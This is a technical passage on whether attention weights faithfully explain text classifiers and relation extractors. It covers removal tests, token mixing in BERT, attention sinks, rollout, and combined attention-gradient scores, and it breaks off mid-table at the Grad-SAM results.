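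Attention gives every word some weight, so DeYoung and colleagues had to decide how many words to count as the rationale. They took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. Their network placed an LSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT. For the two datasets with the longest texts, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, it used simpler word vectors instead of BERT. The table gives comprehensiveness for four ways of ranking the words.

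| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of medical trials (Evidence Inference) | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims (FEVER) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
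| Language inference (e-SNLI) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention scored lower than gradients on comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, and it was far ahead of a random ranking only on film reviews. LIME did best on six, but it computes its scores from how the output changes when words are hidden, so a removal test suits it.

In the sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-ranked words, attention did better than gradients on five datasets, but never by more than 0.015. On language inference, the predicted probability fell more when the words with the most attention were kept (0.583) than when random words were kept (0.487). Yet attention agreed with the human rationales better than gradients did on six of the seven datasets. The words that attention ranked highest looked like good evidence, but the network often predicted almost as well without them.

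### Removal tests on relation extractors

None of these datasets concerns relation extraction, where removal has the advantage of a clear expected result. Once all the evidence for a relation is gone, a system that relies on the text should predict that the text expresses no relation, which is then the correct answer.

By this standard, the six document-level extractors that Chen and colleagues tested did badly, since they kept most of their predictions without the words that the annotators had marked as evidence. Chen and colleagues had guarded against another explanation, that the annotators had missed repeated evidence. After one annotator had marked the evidence for a relation, another tried to infer the relation with those words masked. If that was still possible, the annotator marked more words, and the checks continued until nobody had anything to add. The extractors therefore usually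 kept their predictions on text that was not enough for a careful reader to infer the relation.

Chen and colleagues also replaced words instead of hiding them, which leaves no gaps in the text. They used only facts with a single line of evidence. For 2,002 of these, they reversed the meaning by substituting an antonym or adding "not", and the systems kept 90% to 95% of their predictions. For 5,321 facts they substituted a synonym, which should make no difference, and the systems kept 93% to 99%. In each system, reversing the meaning changed only 3 to 7 percentage points more of the predictions than using a synonym did. An automatically chosen antonym won't always make the relation false, but that can hardly explain why at least 90% of predictions stayed the same.

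Changing the names had a much larger effect. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the entity names within each document, F1 fell from 61–67 to 14–23. These names came from the same document, so unfamiliar names can't explain the fall, as they could when the replacements were new to the systems. However, shuffling can put a city where the sentence needs a person, and that mismatch may itself confuse a system.

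Chen and colleagues also ran something like a test of sufficiency. They gave the systems a short string with the two entity names and, between them, the words that integrated gradients had ranked highest. F1 was lower than with the names alone, although adding the words should have helped if they had been the systems' evidence. The result is hard to interpret because integrated gradients may have picked the wrong words, but the systems may also have done worse because a few disconnected words between two names are very unlike a Wikipedia article.

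These experiments removed words chosen by people or ranked by gradients, not by attention. The extractors often did not need the words that people chose as evidence, but the experiments did not test whether attention would have identified words that the extractors did need.

### Text with gaps

The most common objection to removal tests is that the altered text is unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "was born in" from the first Curie sentence leaves "Marie Curie Warsaw in 1867". If the probability of "born in" then falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence for that relation, or the network may respond unpredictably to broken sentences. Bastings and Filippova, who take this objection from Hooker and colleagues, note that it applies to leave-one-out scores as well as to removal tests of other scores.

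The objection that removing text creates strange input is much weaker for sentences in a bag. Removing one sentence leaves a smaller but ordinary bag, and the training data contain bags of many sizes. Strange input also explains unexpected changes in predictions better than it explains a lack of change. Chen and colleagues' extractors kept most of their predictions despite gaps in the documents, which strange input can't explain. It could partly explain why F1 fell to between 6 and 35 when the researchers masked all the entity names.

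Comparing comprehensiveness scores with those from random removal partly controls for damage to the text, because random gaps damage it too. But the damage may not be equal. Removing a verb usually disrupts a sentence more than removing an adverb, so a method that tends to select verbs could score well for this reason alone.

Hooker and colleagues retrained the network on texts with the same share of material missing, so that gaps would not be unusual input. But the test then describes the retrained network, not the original. If the first birth sentence disappeared from every training bag, a retrained extractor would learn to rely more on the other one. DeYoung and colleagues kept the original network and accepted the risk of unnatural input.

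### Disagreement among the measures

Removal tests may not settle which importance score to trust, but they are at least more direct than checking whether scores agree. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) extended their earlier comparison to five datasets and again argued against using agreement to evaluate attention. Two versions of SHAP, which are meant to approximate the same quantity, provided one of the clearest examples of disagreement. In DistilBERT, Kendall's tau between them was only 0.04 to 0.18. In an LSTM, it was 0.70 and 0.81 on the two sentiment datasets, but 0.22 to 0.40 on tasks with pairs of texts.

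Part of the problem is that tau can be low even when a reader would consider the explanations similar. For one film review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average tau was 0.01 because they ordered the other words differently.

The same kind of disagreement occurs in relation extraction. Tang and Surdeanu report that, for one sentence BERT classified correctly, attention highlighted the key words, along with some noise around the entities. Greedy adding and CXPlain, which both measure how the output responds to changed input, marked more irrelevant words, including "press conference". Either BERT's output was sensitive to those words, or the incomplete sentences made the two methods inaccurate.

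Neely and colleagues recommend that people check whether explanations fit their intuitions, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. This check measures plausibility, so it can't show which of these possibilities is correct. In future work, they plan to use toy data with a ranking that is correct by construction, which would be a better test of faithfulness. Such data would still be needed alongside comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because those measures can also favour different methods. On film reviews, for example, gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency.

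### Newer ways to remove text

More recent methods are designed to make removal fairer. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) criticizes ordinary removal for treating all the selected words alike, even if one scores much higher than the rest. It replaces complete removal with soft removal, which randomly masks parts of each word's vector in proportion to the word's importance.

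Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a version of this test for language models. That version keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words on average, while attention scores kept about 17. Random scores also did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 compared with 0.052 for attention (higher is better).

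Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $T$ words:

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi .$$

For instance, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average without changing the ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies a similar principle to complete removal, changing the same number of tokens for every type of explanation.

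With the correction, Huang and Chan tested last-layer attention in two small language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Averaged over five datasets, attention did better than random scores on sufficiency in both models (0.493 against 0.427 in one, 0.461 against 0.365 in the other), but no better on comprehensiveness (0.768 against 0.779 and 0.507 against 0.499). This resembles the result from *ERASER*, which used very different models and scoring and found attention only slightly more comprehensive than random on most datasets. The results suggest that attention can identify enough text to support an output while missing other text that would also support it.

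Huang and Chan acknowledge that controlling the amount of text doesn't make the altered input natural. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address that problem by testing only changes that a model has been trained to handle. They count a score as faithful only if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much the output will change, and if the change to the input is of a kind that occurred in training.

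Their own model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked words in blocks of text, with anywhere from none to all of a block masked. The mask therefore appeared in training as a stand-in for missing information, whereas models that learn only to predict the next word have no equivalent input. They score a word using integrated gradients along a path from the mask to the real word.

Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work achieved the same effect by masking words during fine-tuning. A developer could fine-tune a BERT-based relation extractor this way, so that the inputs in a later removal test would resemble its training data. The test would apply only to that extractor, not to an existing one.

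Neither reply solves the problem of repeated evidence. Removing one sentence from the Curie bag produces natural input and removes the same number of sentences each time, yet the first birth sentence scores only 0.3. Someone has to remove both birth sentences together to discover that they can replace each other. Trying every combination is easy for a small bag, because the network can reuse the stored sentence vectors. The logit is 2 with one or both birth sentences and no visit sentence, 1.4 or 1.5 with one birth sentence and the visit sentence, 1.7 with all three, and −1 with the visit sentence alone. The network therefore needs a birth sentence, but which one makes little difference. A 30-word sentence has more than a billion combinations of words, so a developer can try only a few and has to choose them using an importance score.

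## What a weight on a word refers to in a deep network

In most networks, an attention weight multiplies a hidden state, which can contain information from the whole sentence. Bastings and Filippova point out that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, and that the vectors at that point may already have mixed in other inputs. Shading a word by its attention weight assumes that the weight applies to that word, but a large weight on "Warsaw" may be a weight on information about "born" that the encoder has stored at that position.

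### How "born" reaches other positions

Suppose an extractor correctly outputs "born in" for the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". In a bidirectional LSTM, the forward pass reads "born" two words before "Warsaw" and can carry information about it to that position. The backward pass can carry the same information to "Curie" and "Marie". After a single layer, every hidden state may contain information about "born". If the attention layer then puts a weight of 0.7 on "Warsaw" and 0.05 on "born", the output may still depend entirely on "born". Tutek and Šnajder note that training a network only to classify texts does nothing to keep each word's information at its own position.

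In a transformer, attention itself moves information between positions. If the query at "Warsaw" matches "born" in the first layer, the layer adds a vector computed from "born" to the vector at "Warsaw". In the next layer, any token that attends to "Warsaw" also receives some information from "born". Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, preserve much of the information already at each position.

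Some relation extractors depend on this movement. In *Matching the Blanks*, Baldini Soares, FitzGerald and colleagues (2019) inserted marker tokens at the start and end of each entity and trained BERT on the marked sentences. In their best design, the classifier receives only the last hidden states of the two start markers, not the state at "born". The same markers appear in every sentence, so apart from their positions, everything that distinguishes one relation from another must come from other tokens. On TACRED's development data, F1 was 70.1 when the classifier used the start markers and 65.7 when it used the classification token (CLS) at the start of the input. The result doesn't show how much of the information came from trigger words and how much from the entities right beside the markers.

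### How much of a word stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. They computed the gradient of each hidden state $e_j$ with respect to the input vector $x_i$ of every token, and divided its length by the total over all tokens:

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j / \partial x_k \rVert} .$$

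In 408 texts averaging 58 tokens, a token's median contribution to its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. By this measure, other tokens would typically account for almost nine-tenths of the sensitivity of the last layer's hidden state at "born".

A hidden state's position still says something about which token it represents. A share of 10.7% is about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. Even in the last two layers, about 70% of tokens were the largest single contributor to their own state, and most of the context came from close neighbours. A linear map could also pick out the original token from the others in the text for 93% of last-layer states. A heatmap of hidden states therefore probably points to roughly the right part of a sentence, but it can't reliably separate "born" from "in" and "Warsaw". These figures describe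 BERT before any training on relations, so an extractor may mix its tokens more or less.

### Different weights with the same layer output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that a head's weights are not always unique. Let row $j$ of a matrix $T$ be the vector that token $j$ would contribute with a weight of 1. For a row of weights $a$, the head outputs $aT$. Adding a change $\tilde{a}$ leaves this output exactly the same if

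$$\tilde{a}T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \tilde{a}_j = 0, \qquad a_j + \tilde{a}_j \ge 0 \text{ for every } j .$$

With $n$ tokens and a head dimension of $d$, at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions satisfy the two equations. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions also satisfies the third condition. In the base version of BERT, $d = 64$, so a text of 128 tokens has at least 63 such directions.

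The Curie bag is the simplest case, with $d = 1$ and one such direction, in which weight could move between the two birth sentences. The transformer result is in one respect stronger than Jain and Wallace's adversarial search, which found alternative weights that kept only the final output nearly unchanged. In the transformer, the alternative weights give the next layer an identical vector, so nothing later in the network can depend on which weights produced it.

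For relation extraction, the proof matters mainly for documents. It guarantees alternative weights only from 66 tokens upwards, and TACRED sentences average 36 words.

For longer texts, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removed the large peak on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a text segment. Effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, which makes them awkward to show as shading. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

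*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof takes the weights as given, without accounting for how the head computes them from queries and keys. When this step is included, whether the weights are unique also depends heavily on the size of the key vectors. The objection resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace.

### The length of the weighted vector

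Even when the weights are unique, they are only one of two factors in a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that the head receives from position $j$ and $f$ is a learned transformation. They measure each position's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$. Suppose that the separator has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, while "born" has a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4. The separator then contributes 0.3 and "born" contributes 0.8, although the separator's weight is three times as large.

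In 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT often behaved like this example. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and full stops, but only −0.06 for other tokens. Heads put large weights on special tokens and punctuation, but these tokens contributed little to the heads' output. Frequent words also tended to have short vectors, a pattern the weights alone did not show.

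Length is a better measure of how much a position adds, but it ignores direction. In the bag model, a sentence affects the logit through $a_n (x_n \cdot r)$, so a long vector at right angles to $r$ contributes nothing. Length also doesn't separate a word's contribution from that of its context, because $f(x_j)$ comes from the hidden state at position $j$, which contains information from other words too.

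### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention weight but carries little content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of these sinks. In BERT, attention concentrates on the classification token in early layers, the separator in middle layers and full stops in late layers. In large language models, the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the start of the text.

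In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of Llama 3.1 405B's attention weight in a typical prompt fell on this marker. Heads whose average weight on it exceeded 0.8 made up 46% of all heads in the 8B version, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

A common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant to the head, so the head can add almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token with a short vector. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the opening marker otherwise. In their example, the marker had the shortest vector and the apostrophe had the longest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that vectors at the sink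 are typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head.

Sinks still affect how well a model works. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, for example from "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread further through Gemma's hidden states when they removed the opening marker. They conclude that sinks limit mixing. In a small model they trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

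*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that sinks carry useful signals, but traces the sinks to a layer that greatly enlarges the first token's hidden state rather than to softmax. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that a sink holds global information that influences the output.

In a model that generates text, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that attention therefore never updates the first token. If the attention sink is a fixed opening marker, its hidden state is the same for every input and can't be evidence about a particular sentence. BERT has no such restriction, so its separators can receive information from every word.

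Leaving the special tokens out of a heatmap can also exaggerate the weight on other words. Suppose a head puts 0.96 of its weight on the separator, 0.03 on "born" and 0.01 on everything else. If a developer drops the separator and rescales the rest, the weight on "born" rises to 0.75. The head's weight then seems to be mostly on the trigger word, although the head may have added almost nothing.

Some newer designs reduce the weight on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compared two softmax models and found that the one with less weight on the first token relied more on the end of the text. A model that puts little weight on the first token can therefore still draw unevenly on the rest.

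### Tracing weights back to the words

If each layer's weights refer to mixtures, one remedy is to follow the mixtures back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to do this. Both begin by averaging a layer's heads into one table $W$ and adding the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I .$$

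Attention rollout then multiplies these tables from the last layer down to the first. Each entry in the product sums the strengths of all paths from a token in the last layer to a word in the input, where a path's strength is the product of its weights. Attention flow, which Brandl and colleagues compared with reading times, instead limits each path to its smallest weight.

A two-layer example with invented numbers shows the difference. In the first layer, "Warsaw" puts a weight of 0.8 on "born" and 0.2 on itself, while "born" and the classification token each put all their weight on themselves. In the second layer, the classification token puts 0.8 on "Warsaw", 0.1 on "born" and 0.1 on itself.

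| Score from the classification token | "born" | "Warsaw" | Classification token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weight | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

For "born", rollout adds 0.05 from the direct path and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from the path through "Warsaw". The last-layer weights make "Warsaw" eight times as important as "born", rollout makes the two nearly equal, and flow puts "born" slightly ahead.

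Abnar and Zuidema tested ordinary attention weights, rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for ordinary weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On DistilBERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the respective correlations with gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The large gains from rollout and flow in the small network may therefore not carry over to a relation extractor built on BERT.

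Both methods assume that the residual connection has exactly half of the influence in every layer, and they ignore the lengths of the vectors, so a sink can look like a major source of information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the hidden states change.

Rollout also does not depend on the model's output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that it gives the same scores whichever class has the highest logit, so an extractor would produce the same heatmap for "born in" and "lived in". *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and compared it with a method that suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering dataset, rollout found the relevant text with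 a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the suppression method. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout and flow favour early tokens in text-generating models unless researchers correct for it.

### Keeping hidden states close to their words

Tutek and Šnajder tried to prevent the problem during training. In their most direct method, called tying, they penalised an LSTM for every difference between a hidden state $h_t$ and the input vector $e_t$ of the word at the same position:

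$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2 .$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the F1 scores of ordinary and tied networks, and the number of points each lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled its attention weights.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tied | Loss from shuffling, ordinary | Loss from shuffling, tied |
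|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (SST) | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| News items | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| Anaemia in discharge summaries | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the output depend much more on which words had the weight. On news items, the average probability of the predicted class from a single word fell from 0.89 to 0.62 (0.5 would mean no preference between the two classes), so most words no longer gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

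Simply attaching the word's vector to the hidden state had much less effect on sentences and news items, where shuffling lowered scores by 4.7 and 2.6 points. A classifier can still use the mixed state without using the attached vector.

The larger losses show that the tied networks depend on their weights, but not that the weights fall on the right words, and most of the datasets have no human rationales to check this against. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof", and it also seems to work less well in deeper networks. In a preliminary test on film reviews, shuffling the weights lowered the score of a three-layer tied network by 21.3 points, about half the loss with one layer.

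Tying hidden states to their own words may harm relation extraction more than it harms these tasks. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and died in France", the extractor has to connect "born" with Warsaw and "died" with France. Hidden states that stay close to their own words can't record those connections. An attention layer that uses entity positions, like the one by Zhang and colleagues, could recover some of them. An extractor that classifies from entity markers could not work with tied hidden states at all, because the markers are useful only for the information they collect from other tokens.

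### Why sentence weights in a bag are different

Selective attention over a bag of sentences avoids the mixing problem without any penalty, because the encoder processes each sentence separately. This is the sentence-level equivalent of Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, where attention agreed much better with gradients.

Each weight in a bag of sentences applies to a whole sentence, so it can't show whether the network used "born" or the two names. A bag has no separator to absorb surplus weight, so an irrelevant sentence may receive it. In *PARE*, the padding seems to absorb this weight for relations that do not hold.

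*PARE* also loses the advantage of separate encoding. It joins the sentences before encoding them, so the hidden states in the sentence about Curie's visit may contain information from the word "born" in another sentence. Information can also mix across sentences in ATLOP and other extractors that encode a whole document at once, and in networks that run a second encoder over the sentence vectors. Developers can check for mixing by changing one sentence and seeing whether the vectors of the others change.

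### A heatmap from the classification token

Tang and Surdeanu compared attention with human rationales using the last layer's weights from the classification token. These weights describe only the final update to that token's vector. In a 12-layer model, the eleven earlier layers may already have moved information about "born" into the vector, and the residual connection can preserve it even if the last layer puts no weight on "born". The output can therefore depend on "born" even when the heatmap shows a low weight for it. A high weight on "Warsaw" doesn't show that the city's name mattered either, because the vector at that position may also contain information about "born".

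There is also little reason to prefer the last layer. Chizhikova and colleagues tested the weights between the entities and the relation word one layer at a time. They found layers 4 and 10 notably informative about the relation, but found no heads that specialised in particular relations. The hidden states identified the relation with an F1 above 0.99, compared with 0.863 for the weights from all heads together, so a picture of the weights leaves out information that an extractor could use.

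For some extractors, a heatmap of the classification token's last-layer attention weights has no connection to the output. In the best design by Baldini Soares and colleagues, the classifier does not use that token's last state, so changing those weights could not alter the prediction. A heatmap for this extractor should at least show the attention weights from the two entity markers.

The attention layer that Su and Vijay-Shanker added to BioBERT feeds the classifier directly, but its weights multiply BioBERT's last hidden states. A large weight on "activates" could therefore reflect the word itself or information its hidden state has collected from the rest of the sentence. Setting that weight to zero would not distinguish the two, so a researcher has to change "activates" in the input and run the whole network again.

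## Scores that combine attention with saliency

Changing a word and rerunning the network tests the word's effect directly, but this is slow for long texts. A gradient estimates the effect of very small changes to every word in a single backward pass, and it accounts for what the network does after the attention layer. Several researchers have therefore combined attention weights with gradients into one importance score. A combined score should improve on both gradients and attention to be worth using. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers who want to find the input words most relevant to a prediction have no compelling reason to use attention, because saliency methods suit that goal better.

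### What gradients add and where they fail

Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient can correct a heatmap that has no connection to the output. In the extractor by Baldini Soares and colleagues, for example, the gradient of the logit with respect to the classification token's last-layer attention weights is zero, so the multiplication removes those weights from the explanation. Each relation also has its own gradients, which can be positive or negative, so the same attention weights can give different explanations for "born in" and "lived in".

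In practice, explanations for different classes may not differ much. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) observed that several gradient methods for image classifiers produce similar heatmaps whichever class they are supposed to explain.

Another weakness is saturation, where the gradients are zero because the logit has already reached its ceiling. *Normal vs. Adversarial* (2021), a study of relation extractors, used integrated gradients to avoid this problem. For an input $x$ and a blank input $x'$, the score is

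$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial o\big(x' + \gamma (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\gamma .$$

Suppose that two sentences about a birth contribute amounts $u$ and $v$ to a logit equal to $u + v$, capped at 1. On the path from $u = v = 0$ to $u = v = 1$, the logit reaches its cap halfway. Each gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so integrated gradients gives each sentence a score of 0.5. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that gradient times input is integrated gradients with a single step. Integrated gradients still depends on the choice of blank input, which in *Normal vs. Adversarial* is a vector of zeros. That study also reports only the size of each word's score, not its sign.

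Gradients can also change abruptly when the input hardly changes. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Its gradient is 1 at an input of 0.01 and 0 at −0.01, although the two outputs differ by only 0.01. When a ReLU's input is near 0, swapping a word for a synonym could therefore change the explanation without changing the prediction.

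### The gradient in the bag model

In the bag model, attention and saliency are closely related. The score of sentence $n$ is $s_n = x_n \cdot r$, and with $b = 0$ the logit $m$ is the attention-weighted average of these scores. A small change to the vector $x_n$ affects the logit in two ways. It changes the sentence's score, which contributes $a_n r$ to the gradient. It also changes the sentence's attention score $e_n = x_n A q$, which changes the weights of all the sentences through the softmax.

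When $e_n$ rises slightly, $a_n$ rises at the rate $a_n(1 - a_n)$ and every other weight $a_k$ falls at the rate $a_n a_k$. The effect on the logit is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial e_n} = a_n(1 - a_n)s_n - \sum_{k \neq n} a_n a_k s_k = a_n(s_n - m) .$$

Adding the two effects gives the full gradient:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_n} = a_n \big[\, r + (s_n - m)\, A q \,\big] .$$

Saliency is the length of this vector, so it equals the attention weight times the length of the part in brackets. If a developer holds the weights fixed while computing the gradient, the second term disappears and saliency becomes $a_n \lVert r \rVert$. Because $r$ is the same for every sentence, saliency then ranks the sentences exactly as attention does. This agreement follows from the algebra, so it is not independent evidence for the weights.

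With the second term, the rankings can differ. In the bag for Marie Curie and Warsaw, $s_n - m$ is 0.3 for each birth sentence and −2.7 for the visit. If $r = (1, 0)$ and $Aq = (0, 5)$, adding up absolute values, as Shahbazi and colleagues do, gives saliencies of 1.25 and 1.00 for the birth sentences and 1.45 for the visit. The visit ranks first despite its weight of 0.1 because the logit is very sensitive to changes in that weight. Effects like this may help explain why saliency matched the annotators much less well than attention did in Shahbazi and colleagues' experiment.

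Multiplying the gradient by the sentence's vector gives

$$GI_n = a_n \big[\, s_n + (s_n - m)\, e_n \,\big] .$$

Gradient times input is flawed because it can change even when the attention weights don't. Softmax depends only on the differences between attention scores, so scores of (ln 5, ln 4, 0) give weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and subtracting 5 from every score leaves those weights unchanged. The table shows gradient times input in both cases, along with two other scores that combine attention and gradients.

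| Sentence | Weight times score, $a_n s_n$ | Gradient times input | Gradient times input, attention scores 5 lower | Gradient of the attention score, $a_n(s_n - m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | 1.0 | 1.24 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie. | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Marie Curie visited Warsaw in 1932. | −0.1 | −0.10 | 1.25 | −0.27 |

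Lowering the attention scores leaves the weights, the sentence scores and the logit unchanged, yet gradient times input now ranks the visit as the strongest support for "born in". This is because gradient times input estimates the effect of shrinking a sentence's vector to zero rather than removing the sentence. A zero vector has an attention score of 0, while the birth sentences now have scores of about −3.4 and −3.6, so setting the visit's vector to zero would give it 94% of the weight and lower the logit from 1.7 to 0.11. Removing the visit would raise the logit to 2.

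### The saliency of the attention itself

Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, took gradients with respect to attention scores instead of input vectors. They studied a language inference network that compares each word $i$ of one sentence with each word $j$ of the other and computes a similarity $e_{ij}$. Softmax then turns the similarities into attention weights. If $S(y)$ is the network's score for its decision $y$, the saliency of the attention between two words is

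$$\left| \frac{\partial S(y)}{\partial e_{ij}} \right| .$$

They paired "A kid is playing in the garden" with three other sentences. The network correctly decided that the first sentence contradicts one in which the kid is taking a nap, supports one in which the kid is having fun, and leaves open whether the kid is having fun with her family. The three attention maps were fairly similar despite the different decisions. The saliency maps differed, and in the third case the link between "kid" and "her family" stood out.

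Ghaeini and colleagues also compared two sizes of the network on the claim that a man ordered a book, first given that John had ordered one and then given that Mary had. The small network failed to connect the names with "man" and gave the same answer both times, while the larger one answered correctly. Their attention maps looked alike, but saliency was concentrated on "ordered" in the small network and on the names in the larger one. This difference plausibly explains why the networks behaved differently, but the evidence comes from a handful of examples, and Ghaeini and colleagues did not check the explanation by changing the input.

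In the bag model, the signed version of this score is $a_n(s_n - m)$, which is the leave-one-out score multiplied by $1 - a_n$. It therefore always has the same sign as leave-one-out, but computing it doesn't require removing any sentences. It also shares leave-one-out's weakness of being zero for every sentence when all the sentences have the same score. Taking the absolute value, as Ghaeini and colleagues did, turns the last column of the table into 0.15, 0.12 and 0.27. The sentence about the visit then looks the most important, and the explanation doesn't show that it counts against the relation.

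### Attention multiplied by its gradient

The most common combined score multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, treating the weights as if they could change independently. In the bag model, the gradient with respect to $a_n$ is $s_n$, so the product is $a_n s_n$, which is the weight times score in the table above.

For one position in a transformer head, the gradient with respect to the weight on position $j$ is $f(x_j) \cdot g$, where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector at $j$ and $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output. The combined score is therefore

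$$\alpha_j \frac{\partial o}{\partial \alpha_j} = \alpha_j \, f(x_j) \cdot g .$$

This score improves on the vector lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured because it also includes direction. An attention sink with a short vector gets a low score, and so does a long vector whose direction has no effect on the later layers.

But the sign of a product can change even when the model's output doesn't. If every sentence score were 3 higher and the constant $b$ were −3 instead of 0, the logit of the Curie bag would still be 1.7, because the weights sum to 1, and the logits of all other bags would also stay the same. The products would become 2.5, 2.0 and 0.2, so the visit would now seem to support the relation. The gradient of the attention score doesn't have this problem, because it compares each sentence with the average for the bag.

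#### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, applied the product to all of BERT's layers and heads. The score of token $i$ is an average over all layers $l$, heads $m$ and tokens $j$:

$$r_i = \operatorname{mean}_{l,m,j} \Big[ A^{lm}_{ij} \, \max\big(0, G^{lm}_{ij}\big) \Big] ,$$

where $A^{lm}_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ receives from token $j$ and $G^{lm}_{ij}$ is the gradient with respect to it. Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because BERT has many tiny weights with negative gradients, and together these can cancel the few large positive products.

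They tested the score on four classification tasks. In one test, they kept only the highest-ranked 20% of tokens (30% for film reviews) and measured the F1 score. In the other, they masked the top 20% and measured the fall in accuracy. Each cell gives the F1 score followed by the fall in accuracy, and higher is better for both.

| Score | Sentences (SST) | News items | Film reviews (IMDb) | Reading comprehension (MultiRC) |
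|---|---|---|---|---|
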